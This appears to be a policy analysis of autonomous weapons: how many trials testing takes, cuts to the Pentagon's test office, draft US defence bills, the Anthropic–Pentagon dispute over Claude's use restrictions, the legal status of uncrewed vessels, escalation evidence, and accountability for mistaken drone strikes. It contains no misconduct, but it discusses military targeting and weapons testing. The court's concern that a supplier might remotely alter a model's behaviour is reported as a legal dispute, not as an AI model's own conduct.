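| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 | $105 million |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1 | $525 million |

Five thousand of these drones would cost $175 million. If every trial destroyed a drone, testing them well enough to expect no more than one wrong attack would therefore cost three times as much as buying them. Testers can save most of that money by flying one drone repeatedly without letting it dive, or by running its software in a simulator. The directive encourages simulation where feasible, but a simulator includes only the conditions its designers thought of.

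The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The haze described earlier causes every drone to attack the wrong object on 2 per cent of days. If testers flew all 300 trials over ten days, there would be an 82 per cent chance that none of those days was hazy, and the drone would probably pass. To have a 95 per cent chance of testing in haze at least once, they would need to test on 149 different days, however many drones they flew each day. When every copy of a weapon runs the same software, testing it in varied places and seasons and against varied enemy decoys is more useful than running many similar trials.

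### Updates, groups and swapped parts

A test result applies only to the software version tested. If a company updated its drone weekly and repeated the 300 trials each time, it would run 15,600 trials a year. The directive does not require this much testing. It requires the safety tests after each change, and a new senior review only if the weapon differs substantially from the approved one. These differences include changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets and likely countermeasures.

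That rule is workable for an occasional upgrade, but a series of small updates could turn the drone into a very different weapon even if none seemed substantial. Officials could prevent this by comparing each version with the one they approved, rather than with the previous week's. They would still have to allow urgent fixes, because delaying a fix for testing leaves a known fault in thousands of drones.

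Drones can also behave differently in a group. Suppose each one tells the others when it finds a radar truck. If one mistakes a bus for a truck, the others may treat its report as confirmation and attack the bus too. Trials of single drones would not reveal this. The directive requires testers to analyse unexpected behaviour of this kind, but flying 100 drones together counts as only one trial. Three hundred trials would take 30,000 individual drone flights, which would cost more than $1 billion if they used up every drone.

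The Pentagon wants interchangeable parts, which increase the number of combinations to test. Four airframes, three recognition programs and three warheads make 36 possible weapons, and testing each one 300 times would take 10,800 trials. Testers do not have to repeat every test when a part changes, since a new warhead, for example, does not alter the camera's images. But the warhead affects the drone's weight and how far the blast reaches, so an attack that was safe for people across the street with the old warhead may not be safe with the new one.

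Swapping parts can also change which rules apply. Adding a warhead to an unarmed scouting drone brings it under the directive, and if the armed drone selects its own targets, it normally needs senior review. A unit may be able to make that change much faster than officials in Washington can review it. Someone therefore has to keep a list of approved combinations of parts, and the units that assemble the drones have to follow it.

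### A smaller test office

Congress created the post of Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the buying programmes would judge how new weapons perform in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the director's office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and decides how much retesting a change requires. It also approves test plans for the largest programmes and others it chooses to oversee. The armed services run most of the tests. A programme to buy cheap drones might never cost enough to come under the office's oversight automatically, even if the Pentagon bought thousands.

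In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. In his memorandum he described some of its work as redundant and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. The department has several layers of testers, so some duplication is plausible. But the Pentagon was also preparing to buy many more autonomous systems, whose software changes more often than an aircraft's engine or a ship's hull.

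The Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to a GAO audit reported by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials told the auditors that weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition. Senior reviewers are supposed to confirm that an autonomous weapon follows the department's AI principles, so they depend partly on this understaffed office.

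The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would make the head of the proposed robotics command the main authority for the command's operational tests. The argument for this is that testing would be faster, because the command would have trained operators, know what its missions require, and be able to test a drone once for all the services instead of waiting for each to do so. Its troops would also suffer if a drone failed in battle, so the commander would have a strong incentive to identify drones that crash or cannot withstand jamming.

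The commander would have less incentive to look for rare cases in which the drone attacks the wrong target. The victims are usually outside the command, and searching for these cases would take time and money from fielding. The same officer might also have bought the drone, promised Congress a delivery date and planned an operation around it. Existing operational test agencies belong to the services that use the weapons, but they are separate from the offices that buy them. The robotics command could keep its speed and reduce the conflict of interest if the independent office approved its test plans and received all the results, including those from failed trials. With half its former staff, that office would struggle to do this quickly.

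### The House and Senate bills

The House and Senate drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence bill both address autonomous weapons. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. These procedures would identify who is responsible for stopping an attack, but would not by themselves give that person a working link to the drone.

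Basumallik and colleagues find the Senate version much more prescriptive. It would write a detailed policy for autonomous weapons into law and set minimum standards that a defence secretary could not simply delete. It repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in several places, which would give the phrase legal force but not necessarily a clearer meaning. The draft does not directly address the existing waiver process, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive reviews.

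The drafts also contain provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. Incident reports would help most if they included near misses, such as a supervisor rejecting a target because the software had mistaken a bus for a truck. Near misses are far more common than attacks on the wrong target, so engineers could learn from them sooner. The House's procedure for identifying the responsible commander also depends on records, and would be of little use to an investigator if nobody had recorded who that commander was.

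Neither version had become law by December 3, 2026, when Congress was still weighing changes to the bill, according to The Washington Sun. The Senate's minimum standards would protect better against a sudden change of policy than the House's instruction to write a new policy. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit it as the technology changed.

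The final bill could close a gap in the defence act of December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but it counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Recognition software for 5,000 drones could fall below that threshold if 200 operators launched them all. For weapons, the number of machines running the software would be a better measure.

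### Can a supplier set limits?

A company that supplies AI can also try to restrict its use by contract. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to the court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, and it refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

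President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from the department's systems within 180 days.

Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei wrote that they might prove critical for national defence, but warned that current models were not reliable enough. Such a warning should be taken seriously because the company that builds a model usually knows more about its failures than a customer does. The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Officials reportedly became concerned after Anthropic asked how the military had used Claude. A commander cannot easily plan an operation that relies on software whose maker might object partway through. The Congressional Research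 Service notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude, or any similar model, in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was mostly about future uses.

Two courts have reached different results because Hegseth used two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and calls the record offered to justify the government's actions "slim". *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers had described narrower limits to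 the court, under which contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

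The June memorandum has since made the Pentagon's position general policy. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Small Wars Journal adds that the order applies to a "repeated pattern of conduct" and that exceptions can last no more than a year. A supplier can still refuse to sell, but it cannot expect to keep both its restrictions and the contract. Its refusal will keep AI out of a weapon only if every other capable supplier also refuses or the government cannot build its own.

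The majority's concern about hidden changes also applies to other suppliers. Any company that sends nightly updates to a fleet of drones could alter their behaviour, by mistake or on purpose. The Pentagon could protect itself by keeping its own copy of the tested software and installing updates only after checking them. That would give suppliers less power over weapons already in service, but it would also delay each correction.

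## The legal status of uncrewed vessels and the risk of escalation

The legal status of an uncrewed ship affects whether other states may seize it in peacetime and whether it may fight in a war. A weapons review determines whether a navy may lawfully use a missile the ship carries, but not the status of the ship itself. To determine that status, lawyers start with the definition of a warship in Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States has not joined the convention but regards most of it, including this definition, as customary law.

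### Four elements of a warship

Under Article 29, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces and carry external marks of its nationality. A commissioned officer whose name is on the official service list must command it, and its crew must be under regular military discipline. The table applies these requirements to a medium USV that the US Navy owns, in three cases. In the first, a naval team ashore steers the vessel. In the second, its software steers while one officer supervises several vessels. In the third, the link has failed.

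| Element | Remote crew | Distant supervisor | Out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows its nationality | Yes, if marked | Yes, if marked | Yes, if marked |
| Commissioned officer in command | Yes, unless the officer must be aboard | Probably, if the officer can give it orders | Disputed, because orders cannot reach it |
| Crew under military discipline | Yes, unless the crew must be aboard | Doubtful, because one supervisor hardly makes a crew | Disputed, because the crew cannot operate it |

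Under a strict reading, a vessel with nobody aboard always fails the last element. The Singapore international studies school RSIS (2024) argues that it may not even be a ship, because Article 94 of the convention requires ships to have crews. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, published by the Beijing think tank SCSPI, accuses Washington of making law by itself when it claims warship status for sea drones.

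The rival reading relies on the purpose of the definition. Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), two US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, trace its wording in *The Warship's Remote Operator* to a 1907 treaty on turning merchant ships into warships. Governments had abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade, in 1856, and they wanted every fighting ship to answer to a state and its military discipline. The lawyers conclude that an officer and crew can serve that purpose from a distance.

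US policy follows this reading. The 2022 edition of the Commander's Handbook, the American sea services' guide to the law, allows a warship's commander and crew to work remotely. The head of the Navy decides which USVs become warships, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022). The 2025 edition of the Newport Manual, a restatement of the law of naval warfare, goes further by accepting that even a vessel operating independently of human decisions may still have a commander and crew ashore or on another ship, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025).

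The same centre at the US Naval War College helped to produce both of these books, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, although the Newport Manual also had authors from several other countries. Many experts in another international group, which met to update the older San Remo Manual, opposed treating certain uncrewed systems as warships, according to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. Marine Technology News (2025) still found no settled legal position at the end of 2025.

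The argument from purpose is strong when a full naval team controls the vessel, since those sailors are under the same discipline as sailors aboard. It is weaker when one officer supervises many vessels, and weakest when nobody can communicate with the vessel. But it would be unworkable for a ship to lose its legal status whenever a satellite link dropped for a minute. A better test would be whether a named officer set the vessel's orders, including those for when the link is lost, and remains answerable for them.

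Putting a person aboard can make a vessel's legal status less certain. In 2023 the American prototypes Ranger and Mariner each carried a civilian master mariner. News reports described a large red button that stopped the ship and gave the civilian manual control within seconds. Cheema and Sarandinaki explain that a civilian captain could make such a vessel a naval auxiliary. Auxiliaries, such as supply ships, may not attack. A vessel that a contractor owned and operated for the Navy would have an even weaker claim to warship status, because it would not belong to the armed forces or have a military crew.

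Smaller uncrewed boats can fight without being warships themselves. Under the US Handbook, a boat launched from a warship can fight as an extension of that ship. The Newport Manual treats the expendable explosive boats used by Ukraine and Russia as weapons, so they don't need a captain, just as a torpedo doesn't. Legal status matters most for the medium uncrewed surface vessel (USV), because it leaves from a pier instead of a warship and is meant to return.

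### Seizure, combat and passage

In peacetime, warships and ships that a government uses only for non-commercial service are immune from seizure by other states. Warship status therefore matters less to this immunity than the debate suggests. An uncrewed surveillance vessel has a good claim to immunity if it counts as a ship, even if it is not a warship. This protection ends in wartime, when the enemy may attack or capture both warships and auxiliaries.

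Warship status matters more for the right to fight. Only warships may attack other ships, stop and search merchant vessels, or capture them. If China denied that a medium USV was a warship, it could call a missile launch from one unlawful, even if the target was a Chinese destroyer. The Lowy Institute's *South China Sea's next legal frontier* warns that such accusations could lead to reprisals. Warship status would also give a USV some rights it could not use on its own, such as searching merchant ships, which requires a boarding party from elsewhere.

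A ship of any kind may cross another state's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, if its passage is peaceful. It may not launch military devices on the way, and an underwater vehicle must surface and show its flag. A coastal state that considered a USV a device rather than a ship could deny it the right of passage. Recognizing USVs as warships would not end such disputes, because China requires foreign military ships to get permission first and the United States rejects that requirement.

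### Lookouts and survivors

The international collision rules require every vessel, including warships, to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing at all times. A remote team with cameras and microphones might satisfy that rule. An officer supervising several vessels cannot watch each one constantly, and a vessel out of contact relies on its software alone. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a constant lookout as a precaution that an uncrewed vessel by definition cannot take. Regulators could change the rule to accept sensors, but they would need to decide how well those sensors must work in fog or at night.

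Rescue is harder to automate. The law of the sea requires ships to help people in danger if they can do so without seriously endangering themselves, and after a battle both sides must take all possible measures to collect survivors. A USV that had just sunk a troopship could not pull anyone from the water, and it probably could not detect them either, since its missiles land far beyond the range of its sensors. *When robots rule the waves* lists duties to people lost at sea among the possible significant barriers to using armed autonomous vessels in some roles.

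Submarines offer a precedent, since they have little room for survivors and are vulnerable on the surface. The Lieber Institute's *Vessels of War* notes that, after long debate, states required the people who controlled submarines to follow the existing law of war. Under the same approach, a USV's commander would keep the duty to survivors, and could report their position or send another ship. The commander could do little if the USV was alone a day's sailing from the nearest crew, so a navy that takes this duty seriously has less freedom to scatter its uncrewed ships.

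### Restraint and temptation

An opponent can seize or sink an uncrewed vessel without killing anyone, whatever the vessel's legal status. According to Vercesi (2026), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg describes two opposing effects of this in *The Remote Revolution*. He calls the first escalation control: leaders who have lost a machine face less anger and less pressure to retaliate than leaders who have lost a crew. The second is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when the consequences of failure are smaller. Leaders may send drones where they would not send people, and opponents may be more willing to attack the drones.

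Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested the first effect with 28 people who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five, each acting as American military planners. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

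None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. Players joked about the lost drone, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". After the loss of a crew, one officer said, "The gloves are off." If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and the same three teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance of all three being in the crewed group would be only 1 in 35.

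Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers in a survey, with responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. This makes it less likely that the small wargame's result was a fluke. But all the respondents were American officers, and elected leaders might react differently.

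The drone teams did not want to ignore the attack. One planned to send fighter escorts with future drones and threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again. The escorts would have put pilots back in danger, so an incident in which nobody died could have led to deaths. The Predator was old and cheap, and players thought little could be learned from its wreckage. Losing a medium USV carrying eight long-range missiles would be more serious, especially if an opponent towed it into port with the missiles aboard.

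### What governments did after real losses

Real cases mostly fit the pattern of restraint.

| Date | What happened | How the owner responded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Turkey shot down a Russian drone | No visible retaliation |
| December 2016 | China took an American undersea glider near the Philippines | Protest, and China returned it after five days |
| June 2019 | Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone | A cyberattack, after the president called off air strikes |
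| August and September 2022 | Iran took three American sailing drones in two incidents | The US Navy sent ships, and Iran released the drones |
| March 2023 | A Russian fighter struck an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and it crashed | Protest, but no military retaliation |
| September 2025 | Poland and its allies shot down Russian drones in Polish airspace | No military retaliation |

The 2019 case is the most revealing because the drone cost about $130 million, so a low price cannot explain the restraint. President Trump said afterwards that it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been aboard. He had still considered air strikes and called them off only at a late stage. Six months later, after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, the United States bombed the militia it blamed and then killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Other events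 had raised tensions by then, but the contrast fits the wargame's results.

The same cases also show why drones are tempting targets. In 2016 the Chinese navy took the glider while its American mother ship was nearby, but left the ship and its civilian crew alone. In 2019 an Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft flying near the Global Hawk. In September 2025, days after the shootdowns over Poland, three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace, and NATO aircraft intercepted them without firing. Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another of his wargames were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft.

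Iran justified the 2022 seizures by saying the sailing drones were a danger to shipping. The US Navy got all three back, but American officials said cameras were missing from the two taken in September. At least some of the American sailing drones in the region were working under contract, which gave them a weaker claim to warship status than a Navy vessel would have. Iran risked little by testing whether the United States would defend them.

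Two older cases suggest that deaths do not always lead to war either. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people, and the United States sent a large naval force but did not strike. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days before diplomats settled the matter. Governments have strong reasons to avoid war whether or not the craft involved carries a crew.

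### More incidents, each less dangerous

The total risk of escalation depends on the number of missions, how often they cause an incident, and how often an incident leads to fighting. If a navy sent 100 crewed patrols a year through disputed waters, 1 per cent of them caused an incident, and 5 per cent of the incidents led to fighting, then fighting would break out on average once every 20 years.

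Now suppose the navy sends 400 uncrewed patrols a year instead, and opponents interfere with 5 per cent of them because nobody is aboard. That would cause 20 incidents a year instead of one. Even if each incident were ten times less likely to lead to fighting, fighting would break out every 10 years on average, twice as often as before.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. There is fairly good evidence that a single drone loss is less likely to cause retaliation. On the other side of the calculation, Lin-Greenberg cites research finding that American officials and the public are more willing to approve missions by drones than by crewed aircraft. The MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that drone operations have spread without necessarily provoking major military responses. But the incidents may not be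 independent. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring harsher responses, particularly from states with few drones to spare.

### When no officer is there to interpret a manoeuvre

In both mechanisms, leaders know what happened and choose how to respond. A fight could also begin because software misinterprets another vessel's movements. For example, a Chinese coastguard ship might steer towards an American USV to photograph it. On a crewed vessel, an officer might notice sailors holding cameras, call the ship by radio and wait. The USV's software might detect only a large vessel on a collision course and turn sharply into the path of a third ship. If the USV had an automatic gun, the mistake could kill people.

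The coastguard captain may also be unable to tell whether a USV that does not answer the radio is out of contact, under orders to stay silent or preparing to attack. CIMSEC's *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* (2023) argues that encounters at sea can escalate through very local misunderstandings, and that uncrewed vessels change several of the conditions that cause these misunderstandings, including communications and awareness of the surroundings.

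Officers make such mistakes too. In August 1964, bad weather and false radar returns led American crews in the Gulf of Tonkin to report an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats that appears never to have happened. The report helped bring the United States into open war with North Vietnam. Recorded sensor data from a USV might have given leaders in Washington better evidence, but they would have had to wait to examine it before responding.

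*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run by RAND, an American research institute, about a future conflict in which armed forces used autonomous systems widely. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to show resolve. That signal is hard to read because an opponent can see a ship move closer but cannot see a change in its software settings.

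The RAND game shows how such escalation could happen but not how likely it is, and Wong and colleagues recommend trying more scenarios. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a larger set of crisis games, randomised simulations run in early 2023, in which players faced a rival with varying levels of AI. The differences had no observable effect on the players' strategy, which suggests a lower risk of escalation. However, those games tested how people plan when unsure about a rival's AI, whereas the danger at sea is that machines will act before people can plan.

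### Rules that both sides can check

In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, proposes reducing these risks through confidence-building measures. These are political commitments that make military behaviour more predictable, and they are easier to agree on than a treaty. He considers a ban on autonomous weapons at sea unrealistic.

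The existing agreements have gaps. In 2014, two years before China took the glider, the United States and China agreed in a memorandum not to shine lasers at each other's personnel or board each other's military vessels without consent. But the memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships, Shugart writes in War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, and it does not mention blinding a machine's sensors or jamming its controls.

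Shugart proposes that the United States and its allies first declare that they will apply the current rules to uncrewed craft. Small amendments agreed with China would come next, followed by a fuller agreement. The fuller agreement would include radio frequencies on which crewed ships could contact uncrewed ones, a promise not to blind navigation sensors, and a way to announce that a craft was out of control. Either side could suspend any of these measures at any time, except a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft.

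CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, tested the proposals in a tabletop exercise set about six years in the future. In the scenario, an American carrier group supported the Philippines against China in the South China Sea, and both sides had large uncrewed forces. The participants concluded that the United States should adopt the rules even if China refused. Shugart argues that this would constrain the Navy little, because it would probably program its vessels to behave that way anyway. The exercise also suggested that both governments might set the rules aside in a serious crisis, when they could attack a machine as a step short of attacking people.

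Similar agreements suggest that rules can help modestly. They help most when neither side wants an incident, and do little to stop a captain who has orders to cause one. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the number and severity of collisions between their navies, but Soviet warships still bumped American ships in the 1980s. Shugart accepts that confidence-building measures would probably not have prevented the Russian collision with the Reaper in 2023.

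Markings and lights are among the easiest measures to check because anyone nearby can see them. They would let a foreign captain recognise a vessel as uncrewed and know whose it was. But if a USV signalled that it had lost contact, an opponent would also learn that nobody could respond if the opponent's sailors boarded it. The signal would be safer if there were also an agreement not to board and an American ship or aircraft close enough to notice a violation.

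Hotlines could also help by letting an officer explain, before the other side fires, that a USV has malfunctioned. The United States and the Soviet Union had military links that could serve this purpose. China has often rejected American efforts to restore such links and, in Shugart's view, treats the links as a reward for good behaviour. A call between capitals would also be too slow when two vessels are a few minutes apart, so the duty officer responsible for the USV needs to be reachable on an ordinary ship's radio channel.

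Keeping heavy weapons off uncrewed ships would address a more serious danger, that an opponent might attack them and misjudge the American response. A medium USV with eight missiles is a tempting first target, because an opponent could destroy the missiles without killing anyone and might expect the United States to hold back. Lin-Greenberg's results could encourage that expectation, although he tested the loss of an unarmed aircraft. But in a crisis where each side feared the other's first salvo, American commanders might treat the sinking of several armed USVs as the start of the war.

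Shugart does not propose a general ban on such weapons, but besides the nuclear ban, he suggests that in a crisis either side could announce areas where its uncrewed vessels would operate unarmed. He himself lists nuclear weapons aboard an uncrewed craft as hard to verify. Conventional missiles are easier to verify when they are visible, but the Navy plans to carry them in shipping containers, which could equally hold a radar. To convince China that a USV was unarmed, the Navy could send it out with an empty deck and rely on sensors built into the hull.

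## Who is responsible when an attack goes wrong

Suppose a commander approves the launch of 200 one-way attack drones against the radars of enemy warships. The orders confine the drones to one area of sea for two hours, and their software picks the individual targets. After 40 minutes, jamming cuts the link to all of them. One drone then mistakes a ferry's navigation radar for a warship's and hits the ferry, killing 19 passengers.

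This case is invented. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016), a law article on accountability for autonomous weapons, starts from a similar one, in which a machine armed with torpedoes patrols for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship. Nobody in either example meant to kill civilians, so investigators have to look for fault in earlier decisions.

### From the designer to the state

| Who | What they may have known | What they could have done | Main body of law |
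|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The software confuses some civilian radars with naval ones | Improve it, or warn the buyer | Contract and product liability |
| Tester | No trial took place near ferries | Run such trials, or report the gap | Military or civil service discipline |
| Approving official | The test results and their gaps | Limit the drones to waters without ferries | Rules on weapons reviews, and oversight by Congress |
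| Commander | The ferry routes and the risk of jamming | Choose a smaller area or a shorter time | The law of war and military criminal law |
| Supervisor | The link was getting worse | Recall the drones before it failed | Military criminal law |
| State | Whatever its officials and troops knew | Any of the above | State responsibility |

Whether any of them did wrong depends on the details. If the testers recommended keeping the drones away from ferry routes and an official left that condition out of the approval, the official is largely to blame. If the commander received the condition and ignored it, the commander is largely to blame. But if all 300 trials went well, no ferry was due to sail that day, and the link failed without warning, then everyone did a reasonable job even though 19 people died.

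Designers are hard to hold accountable. Crootof cites a study describing how teams write programs with millions of lines of code, so no single programmer knows the whole program or can be certain what a command will do. A 1988 US Supreme Court ruling also shields military contractors from many lawsuits if they followed precise, government-approved specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. This gives companies a reason to report faults they have found, but little reason to look for more.

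The testers may have done honest work too. By the earlier calculation, 300 clean trials would still allow for two wrong attacks in a launch of 200. The supervisor is the easiest person to find afterwards but had the least power. Once the link failed, the supervisor could only watch a map of last known positions.

### Why a mistake is rarely a war crime

War crimes generally have to be wilful, and Crootof explains that this usually means intentional or reckless. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Someone who should have noticed the risk but did not usually commits no war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in cases about attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The United States, Russia and China have not joined that court.

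The commander's order helped to cause the deadly attack on the ferry, but to convict the commander, a prosecutor would also have to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is especially hard when software behaves unpredictably, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025).

Large launches make recklessness harder to judge. Suppose a commander launched 200 drones, knowing that each had a 1 in 200 chance of hitting a civilian vessel. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one drone hits a civilian vessel is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The prosecutor should use the 63 per cent, because the commander approved the whole launch. It looks reckless to go ahead without a very good reason, knowing that a civilian vessel would probably be hit, even though any one drone would almost certainly not hit one.

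National military law can go further. American courts-martial, for example, can punish negligence, though they seldom do so after mistaken strikes. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. Its investigators found breaches of the law of war but no war crime, because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

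Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not fill the gap when the subordinate is a drone, because a drone has no intentions and so cannot commit a crime, and punishing it would achieve nothing. The doctrine still covers the people around the drone. If planners deliberately drew the attack area across a busy ferry route, and the commander found out and let the plan stand, the commander could be liable for the planners' crime.

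Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for fully autonomous weapons. This fits the ferry case if everyone was careful, but it is less clear how often such cases would arise. In the Patriot shootdowns, tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, and the Army did not tell its crews. Responsibility is much easier to assign when an investigator finds that somebody ignored a warning.

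### Sparrow's argument

The best-known philosophical version of the problem is older than most of the weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The designers cannot fairly answer for a choice that they could neither control nor predict, particularly if they had warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong target.
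3. The commander cannot fairly answer for it either if the machine really chose its own target, because the order did not determine the choice.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. Using such a machine in war is therefore wrong.

Sparrow argues that requiring someone to be responsible for deaths in war is the least respect people owe their enemies. He thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why the killing happened. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, and objects only to weapons for which typically nobody can be held responsible. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't fully control them but are too young to be blamed.

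Sparrow's own example is very different from the ferry case. An aircraft directed by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own, such as frightening other soldiers. Sparrow says that existing weapons are more like long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The drone in the ferry case misread a radar signal and had no reasons of its own, so on Sparrow's account the commander can probably be held responsible for the attack.

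The argument therefore has less force against the drones that armed forces are buying now than its title suggests. But Sparrow thinks it odd to treat a weapon like a badly aimed shell when its makers advertise it as smart, and the comparison gets worse as the software makes more of the decision. He also doubts that a final human approval solves the problem, since the person giving it may depend on information that software has already interpreted. A supervisor who sees only the label "naval radar" is relying on the software's interpretation.

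### Three ways to fill the gap

Many critics reject the claim about the commander, arguing that anyone who sends out an unpredictable weapon has still chosen to send it, much as someone who keeps a tiger is responsible for what it does. The philosopher Michael Robillard reaches a similar conclusion in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (Uehiro blog, 2017), writing that there are "no killer robots, just us". This argument is strong if the commander knew how unreliable the drones were, but weak if someone else had hidden the test results. Even if the commander knew, the argument makes them responsible for a dangerous launch, not for deciding to kill 19 passengers, and the families might reasonably find that unsatisfying.

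Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command, in which several people already share responsibility for one action. This fits the ferry case, where the designer, the officials and the commander each controlled part of the risk. However, each of them could blame the others. Sharing responsibility works only if everyone's part is clear beforehand. For example, the tester could sign for the trials, the official for the conditions of use, and the commander for the area and the time.

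One senior person could instead accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility. Victims' families would know who was responsible, and the person signing would have a strong reason to check the test results first. It would also be less unfair than blaming a commander who never agreed to take responsibility. But a general who signs for 5,000 drones still cannot control them, and the signature would mean little if the penalty were only a reprimand or the general had retired before the attack.

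Marta Bo, replying to another legal scholar in the Harvard National Security Journal, disputes that mistakes in war must leave gaps in accountability, with or without AI. She is right that a mistake can still be someone's fault. Someone decided how well to check the area, how long to let the drones search and what they should do without a communications link, and investigators can examine each decision.

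### Compensation without a culprit

A state can be responsible for an attack even if no individual is. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation, where the case calls for it, if it breaks the convention's rules. If a drone attack broke those rules, the victims' families would not have to show which officer was at fault, and the state could not excuse itself by blaming the software, since its own forces launched the drone.

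A state is still responsible only if it has breached international law. Crootof (2022) points out in *War Torts* that nobody is liable for harm that is lawful but unintended, however many civilians suffer. If the planners did everything feasible to keep the drones away from civilian vessels, the state may owe the victims' families nothing. International law also gives the families no individual remedy, so they would normally depend on their own government to make a claim for them.

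Crootof proposes making states pay for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the victim can claim damages. In 2016 Crootof argued that states should be strictly liable for actions by autonomous weapons that would otherwise be serious violations of the law of war. Claimants would have to prove that the state's weapon caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A later article extends the idea to lawful acts of war that harm civilians. Crootof compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured large numbers of strangers and courts developed modern tort law in response.

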